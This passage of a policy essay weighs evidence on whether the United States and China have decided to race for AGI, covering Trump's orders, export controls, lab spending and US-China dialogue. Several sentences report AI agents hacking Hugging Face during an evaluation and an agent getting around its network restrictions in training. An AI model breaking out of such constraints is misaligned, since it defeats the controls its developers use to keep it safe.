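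The share also depends on which computers the measure includes. If it includes all those the government has a legal right to commandeer, the share might be near 100 percent from the start in a country with a law like the Defense Production Act. If it includes only those working on government tasks, a single order could raise the share from 5 percent to 80 percent in a week, and that order would be an identifiable decision.

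Transformer treats central control of computing power as necessary for any serious state-led attempt to develop AGI at scale. That is reasonable if the state runs the attempt itself. But a state could also race through private companies and might never control more than 5 percent of the computing power itself. It would remove every rule that slows the companies down and block its rival's access to chips.

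### A slow build-up and a late decision

The two accounts can be combined. A country's AI industry may grow for years without any decision to race, until a shock leads the government to centralize the work under its control. Aschenbrenner predicts something like this. He writes that Washington will accept the need for a project "slowly at first, then all at once", and compares the change to the spring of 2020, when American officials went from playing down Covid to shutting most of the country within weeks.

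He suggests two likely shocks. One is a frightening demonstration, such as an AI breaking into critical computer systems by itself. The other is the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the American laboratories.

Events like both of these have now happened. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. Rendall and colleagues cite reports of this incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. Anthropic, another American AI company, has accused three Chinese firms of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities, according to Arbel and Tokson. Neither event led the US government to take over the laboratories. Perhaps they were not frightening enough, but an analyst should be wary of an account that dismisses as too small every shock that fails to produce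 the project.

The comparison with Covid also fits the theory less well than Aschenbrenner suggests. Congress did vote for trillions of dollars on particular days, but an emergency can also speed up a series of small decisions without combining them into one. State governors and mayors, not the president, ordered shutdowns one after another, and many companies had already sent their staff home.

Still, the combined account is probably the most plausible of the three for the United States. Companies can pay for the build-up, so nobody has to decide on it, but they are unlikely to merge or hand over their computers unless the government forces them to. China may be different, since the Communist Party has many informal ways to direct a company and might not need a dramatic legal step.

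The build-up would also give rivals less warning. Once a country has a suitable law, the data centres and the researchers, its leaders could concentrate those resources on AGI within weeks of deciding to race. Before the decision, a rival's spies might find that the leaders were hedging, or that they had never thought about racing.

Foreign analysts may misread a long period like this. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers from Perry World House, considers whether the greatest danger comes from the race itself or from the ambiguous years before AGI. During those years a rival could mistake commercial growth for a secret state programme, or the reverse.

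Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted in 2025 that a race was under way, partly because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between laboratories and countries, and companies still released many leading models for anyone to download. If all three changed within a few months of a shock, the most likely explanation would be a decision to race, whereas changes that came one at a time over several years might each have a commercial cause.

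An intelligence service can also look for a conditional plan. Officials who expect a crisis might already have drafted an order to reserve the country's chips and agreed on what would justify using it. A spy could steal the draft and learn who would have to sign it, but the draft, like a navy's contingency plan, would not prove that anyone was committed to using it.

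## Whether the United States and China have decided to race for AGI

By late November 2026, neither Washington nor Beijing had announced that it would race for AGI, meaning that it would try to build it first and give something up to do so. Both had issued many plans, orders and speeches about AI. Several of the American ones look at first like a decision to race.

| Date | American act | What it does | A decision to race for AGI? |
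|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Tells agencies to cut regulation and speed up data centres | No, a step in a build-up |
| November 2025 | Genesis Mission order | Joins government laboratories' computers and data for AI-assisted science | No, a step in a build-up |
| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six companies promise internal controls and outside audits | Neither |
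| September 2026 | Order on the term "Super Intelligence" | Renames AI in government documents | Neither |
| September–November 2026 | Trump's refusals to slow AI down | Leave the pace to the companies | A decision, but a smaller one |
| October 2026 | Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates federal AI policy and reports within 120 days | No, a step in a build-up |
| November 2026 | Tighter chip export controls | Restrict Chinese use of advanced chips, including chips abroad | No, a step in a build-up |

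### What the White House means by a race

The Trump administration called its 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. The introduction said that whoever had the largest AI "ecosystem" would set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), summarises the plan as a call to examine and remove regulations that hinder American leadership. Officials could do all of this without intending to build AGI, although cheaper and faster data centres would help companies that do intend to build it.

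The Genesis Mission sounds more like a central AGI project, but the executive order gives the Department of Energy a narrower job. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), the department is to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and data into one system that uses AI to speed up scientific research. The order, which Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* reprints, does begin by declaring that America is "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI, and ExecutiveGov reports that Chris Wright, the Energy Secretary, compared the mission to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. A rival government that was told only about Wright's comparison would have been badly misled about the mission.

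Genesis still matters to a possible race because it gives the state closer ties to the people who could build AGI. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025) reports that representatives of 24 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, attended the first official meeting on 18 December. If a president later wanted a central project, some of what it required would already be in place.

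### "Super intelligence" is a new name for AI

In the autumn of 2026, American officials began to say that their country must lead the world in "super intelligence". A foreign analyst might take this to mean that the United States had made AGI, or something beyond it, a national goal.

On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full text, which defines the new term as whatever existing law calls artificial intelligence. That law covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, so the new term includes programs that recommend films. The newspaper describes the change as an attempt to improve the technology's image. It cites a poll in which 71 percent preferred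 stricter guardrails on AI and 73 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community.

The order gives Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a definition for Congress that reflects what the most advanced systems can do. If Congress adopted a definition that covered only systems more capable than people, a promise to lead in super intelligence would become much more specific.

Trump used the new term on 4 October when he announced the Super Intelligence Force. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* quotes his instruction that it coordinate the government's work so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, with officials from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the office that manages federal staff. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports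 that the force has 120 days to study risks and opportunities and recommend what role the government should play. That assignment suggests the government had not already settled on a central AGI project.

Clayton, who will help write the recommendations, told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". This is some evidence of his disposition, but he did not say what he wanted to be first at.

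### People asked Trump to slow down

A policy that grows in small steps can continue for years because nobody has asked the person who could stop it. In the United States, people asked that person several times in 2026.

The question became pressing in the spring, when Anthropic's model Mythos proved extremely good at finding security flaws and the company withheld it from the public. In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models. Trump then cancelled the release of one version of an order on the subject. On 2 June he signed a narrower one, which doesn't compel companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). In August, Fortune (2026) reported that officials had drafted a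 voluntary framework for vetting models before release, and that the White House did not plan to publish it.

In September the request came from the industry itself, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked for outside evaluators in the laboratories, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed about the pace, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

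On 26 September, the day after a summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". At a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said his country opposed "anything to control or stifle SI" but had to be careful with the technology's "bad elements", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

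Trump's refusal was a decision, like Nixon's choice to continue with multiple-warhead missiles after the Senate had asked him to seek a halt. So it is no longer true that nobody in Washington has decided anything about the pace of AI.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. If so, he accepted some extra danger to keep a lead, which makes his refusal look more like a decision to race.

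Trump can want a lead in AI, and refuse to slow the leading companies down, without intending to reach AGI first. Whoever leads in AI generally will probably reach AGI first, but people don't intend everything they expect to follow from what they do. On Bratman's account, someone who intends a result also plans around it. If Trump intended to reach AGI first, his officials would be working out how much computing power it required and who would get it. If he only wanted American companies to keep their lead, he could leave that planning to them.

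The accord Trump signed with six companies on 29 September suggests that he was leaving the decision to them. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of control: rules inside each company, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company could comply with all of them whether it raced for AGI or stopped.

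### Keeping chips from China, and selling them

Export controls are the only American policy aimed directly at slowing China. The Biden administration banned sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and the Biden and Trump administrations have revised the rules repeatedly since. In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department extended the restrictions to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026) reports a finding by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that Chinese companies had remotely used Nvidia chips in data centres in Malaysia and other countries.

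These controls would help the United States win a race for AGI. They would also keep the chips from the Chinese army, which the commission says is seeking Nvidia's best chips for military AI. Officials with either aim, or both, could have written these controls.

The exceptions are more informative. American companies may still sell China the H200 under licence, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls Nvidia's second-tier chip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government whose top priority was reaching AGI first would probably not let its rival buy such a chip. Supporters of the sales argue that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. They may be right, but that is a reason to sell chips if the aim is to win customers rather than to reach AGI first.

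### Who decided to spend $725 billion?

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, 77 percent more than in 2025, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. That is about twenty times the cost of the Manhattan Project, which was very roughly $35 billion in today's money. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their planned spending.

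That figure is the sum of four boards' plans, and each board had its own reasons. No government or single company decided on the total. Much of the equipment will run ordinary services that customers already pay for. A company may also build data centres mainly because it fears falling behind the other three.

The laboratories, though, have definite plans. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI set itself the target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it is arranging other work around that target. A Chinese intelligence officer who wanted to know whether Americans intended to build AGI would have learned more from the laboratories in San Francisco than from the White House.

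The companies have also done most of the slowing down. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August after its agents hacked Hugging Face. In September, after an agent got around its network restrictions during training, OpenAI said it would pause all other tool-use training of its most capable models. It also shelved a model it had planned to release in October. Anthropic halted its external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

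These pauses are evidence against the idea that Washington was using the companies to race. If it had been, someone in the government would probably have objected when the leading laboratory stopped training, and there is no public sign that anyone did. The pauses are weaker evidence that the companies were not racing, because most were short or partial, each followed an accident, and the companies chose when to resume. In February Anthropic had dropped its pledge to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and adopted a conditional plan to continue development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

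### What a Chinese spy would find in Washington

Under the full-access test, someone reading the American government's papers in late November 2026 would find a settled intention to stay ahead of China in AI. They would also find Trump committed to light regulation and to keeping advanced chips, except the H200, out of Chinese hands. They could report all this with confidence, and could learn most of it from the newspapers.

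He would probably not find a plan for the United States to reach AGI by some date, or an order to give up other aims for it. The public record can't rule out either. Outsiders have not read some important AI papers, such as the unpublished framework for vetting models, and they would see even less of a secret programme. But a large programme would need money, chips and people from the companies, and each of those would be hard to hide from the companies' staff.

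He might also find a draft plan to take control of the laboratories after a disaster or a Chinese breakthrough, though Trump may never have seen it.

The record is consistent with a build-up that companies are carrying out and the President has decided not to interrupt. He could change his mind quickly. His own staff were preparing to act as gatekeepers in May, but by August they were writing voluntary rules.

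### What Beijing has planned

China's government writes longer plans than Washington does, but AGI has only a small part in the published ones. The State Council's AI plan of July 2017 set three goals: to keep up with the world's leaders by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the main centre of AI innovation by 2030. American intelligence agencies judge that China aims to displace the United States as AI leader by the same year. The 2017 plan was a decision to compete for leadership in AI, made when hardly anyone in either government was talking about AGI.

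China's top leaders made their clearest statement about AGI on 28 April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, when a Politburo meeting called on officials to "attach importance" to developing general artificial intelligence and to guard against its risks. The previous month Zhu Songchun, who directs a government-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, had urged China to give AGI the same status as the programme that built its bombs and first satellite. The Politburo's statement gave AGI official approval but set no target and named nobody to lead the work. In January 1955, by contrast, Mao's colleagues approved a nuclear programme and put three senior leaders in charge of it.

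Later documents are mostly about using AI. The "AI Plus" initiative, which the State Council published in August 2025, aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and foreign cooperation. Its targets are for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. In October 2025 the Party's leaders set out guidelines for the 2026–30 five-year plan, calling for breakthroughs in basic theory and core technology and for China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications. Xi had told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI work should be strongly oriented towards applications.

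None of these decisions is a decision to race for AGI. AI Plus and the five-year plan are also steps in a build-up, since both call for more chips, data and computing power, which a later AGI project would need.

Chinese companies state the aim much more openly. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's goal was AGI. In February 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, told investors that AGI was Alibaba's primary objective, and the company promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI equipment over three years. That September he said the final goal was superintelligence. The state's dedicated AI investment fund, which started in January 2025, had about 60 billion yuan, less than a sixth of Alibaba's plan. This comparison understates the state's part, because local governments also provide subsidies, land and cheap electricity.

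Xi met Liang, Alibaba's founder Jack Ma and other business leaders in February 2025, three days before Wu made his announcement. Xi could have told them to drop AGI, but evidently did not. Outsiders do not know whether he has ever considered the question in those terms.

### Is Beijing pursuing AGI?

Some American analysts think that the Chinese government is pursuing AGI in earnest. When the U.S.-China commission proposed an American AGI programme in November 2024, one of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, have made a more careful case, based on Chinese scientific papers and local government plans. They argue that the state supports several routes to AGI besides the large language models that dominate American work. One of these is "embodied"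 AI, which learns by acting in the real world. Their 2025 report on Wuhan says the city is putting such systems into factories, shops and public services, and treats this as a path to AGI.

If they are right, the usual contrast between applications and AGI is misleading. A ministry that puts robots in a thousand factories would both raise output and collect the experience that a more general system needs. American analysts who looked only for giant language models could miss this route to AGI.

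The argument's weakness is that it relies heavily on what scientists and city officials write. Both have reason to use ambitious language when they are asking Beijing for money, much as Homi Bhabha did when he told Indians how cheap a nuclear explosion would be. Zhu's proposal shows that a well-placed scientist wanted a national AGI programme. It is also mild evidence that China did not have one in March 2023, because he would otherwise have had little reason to ask.

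Other analysts think Beijing puts applications first. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Selina Xu argued in *The New York Times* in August 2025 that China was far less concerned with surpassing human intelligence than with using the AI it already had. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the direction of Chinese AI partly to Beijing's policy and partly to constraints on the industry, and says developers in China are racing "along other axes of progress".

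A Chinese company that can't get enough advanced chips will work on cheap, efficient models whatever its government wants, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what Beijing prefers. If it could get the chips, the same company might train the largest model it could. To find out what Beijing prefers, an analyst needs cases in which Beijing had a choice.

### Free models and unbought chips

China can buy the H200 chip, which is better than most of what Chinese factories make. Bessent said on 20 November that there had been a "paucity of orders" as the Chinese tried to build their own chip industry. He thought they were probably many years behind. If Xi had decided that reaching AGI before the Americans mattered more than his other aims, he would presumably want every H200 on offer. The small number of orders suggests that he would rather be independent of American suppliers than go faster.

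Bessent had just been defending American chip policy, so his account needs checking against sales figures. The Chinese firms that rented Nvidia chips abroad may also have had less need to buy H200s at home. A leader who expected a long race might sensibly build his own chip industry first, since the United States could cut off the supply at any time. The unbought chips are therefore much stronger evidence against a hurried race for AGI than against a patient one.

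Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also give away many of the country's best models. They publish the "weights", the numbers that make a trained model work, so that anyone can download and run it. Xi encourages this. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he urged countries to take up the opportunities of open-source AI and said its development "should not be a solo performance by a single country".

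A state trying to reach AGI first would eventually want to keep its best work to itself, as the Soviet Union did after August 1945. China's openness with its AI models therefore suggests that its leaders do not yet treat them as a decisive weapon.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds a different plan behind the free models. In a report on Chinese AI dated 20 November, it calls their distribution a deliberate strategy, backed by state policy and money, to make the world depend on China. It compares the models to Huawei's cheap equipment, which had spread through American telephone networks before Washington acted. The committee is a political body making a case for legislation, and companies competing on price can also produce widespread adoption. Even if the committee is entirely right, it has found an intention to win users rather than to race for AGI. Washington's Action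 Plan sets much the same goal for American technology.

According to the same report, much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. If so, Chinese firms are following the leaders closely, which costs less than leading. A government could support that for years without deciding whether it wants to be first.

### What an American spy would find in Beijing

A reader with full access in Beijing would find settled plans to spread AI through the economy by set dates and to make advanced chips in China. He would also find companies that intend to build AGI, and officials who know this and help them. On the published evidence, he would more likely than not find no settled plan for the state to build AGI first.

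That conclusion is less certain than the one about Washington. Nobody like Amodei is publicly asking Xi to slow down, and newspapers do not report his answers to private questions. Power in Beijing is also concentrated enough that he could have decided and told very few people. An outsider who finds no decision in the five-year plan cannot tell whether Xi has made one, just as an outsider reading Putin's speeches in January 2022 could not tell whether he had decided to invade Ukraine.

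A secret AGI project would probably leave more visible signs than Putin's decision did. His army was already in place, but the project would have to gather chips, electricity and several hundred of the country's best researchers. Many of them now publish papers under their own names, and some would stop. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. This could have been an early sign of secrecy, but a government might also do it just to prevent detentions or the loss of trade secrets.

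### One dialogue with two names

At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a report on ChinaTechNews, quotes the two governments' sentences, which are almost identical apart from the name. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) does not use the American term either.

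*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House claimed the two sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry was more guarded. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, it said it "respects the US side's wording" and thought all parties could seek consensus as the technology developed.

The two governments' choice of words doesn't show that Washington wanted to discuss superintelligence and Beijing only ordinary AI. Four days after the summit, Trump signed the order under which the American phrase means ordinary AI. Beijing's wording is about as weak as evidence, since Beijing had an obvious reason not to adopt a slogan of Trump's. When the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, they talked about superintelligence without discussing what it meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US,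 China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that the dialogue is led by Bessent and He Lifeng, the vice premier who handles trade with the United States, and that they held a first session during trade talks in September. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He said Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

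Two governments can cooperate and race at the same time. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and went on building missiles for decades. Bessent sees no conflict between the two. He said on his return from Shenzhen that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

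Neither announcement of the dialogue mentions a slowdown. When Trump refused brakes, he was responding to American executives and to regulation in general, not to an offer from Xi, who has not publicly made one.

### What the intelligence services have said

No American or Chinese intelligence service appears to have published a judgement on whether the other country has decided to race for AGI. The American judgement about 2030 concerns leadership in AI. The House committee's report has a classified annex, and the U.S.-China commission's findings concern chips and military uses, but neither body is an intelligence service. China's services publish almost no such judgements about the United States.

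A published American judgement of China's intentions would now be somewhat hard to interpret, because Clayton heads the intelligence agencies that would have to make it and also leads the task force meant to keep America ahead. If his analysts reported that China had not decided to race, they would weaken one of the main arguments for the task force, though they may well report honestly anyway.

A published judgement that Beijing was racing could also help to start a race, if Chinese officials expected Washington to speed up in response.

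### Evidence that would change the answer

The first document to watch in Washington is the report from Clayton's task force, due by about the beginning of February 2027. A recommendation for a single government-led project, with a budget and a target, would be close to a conditional plan, and Trump's approval would make it an intention. An order reserving chips for such a project would be stronger evidence, since other customers would have to go without. A ban on selling the H200 to China would also be stronger evidence if officials justified it by the need to reach AGI first.

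A White House memorandum might instead show that Trump rejected a national AGI programme his advisers had proposed. He would then have decided not to race, and the companies alone would be responsible for the continued growth of the laboratories.

In Beijing, the most telling change would be an order to stop publishing the weights of the best models. A company might stop on its own to charge for them, so an analyst would want to know whether several companies had stopped in the same month and who had told them to. A rush of orders for the H200 would suggest that speed had become more important than self-reliance. Replacing targets for how many people use Chinese AI with a target for what it can do would be stronger evidence than another speech about leadership.

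A formal offer of a mutual slowdown would require each leader to consider whether he wanted to be first to build AGI, and his staff to write down the reasons for his reply. A leader could still refuse out of distrust rather than a wish to be first, but intelligence officers would know which meeting to investigate to learn his reasons.
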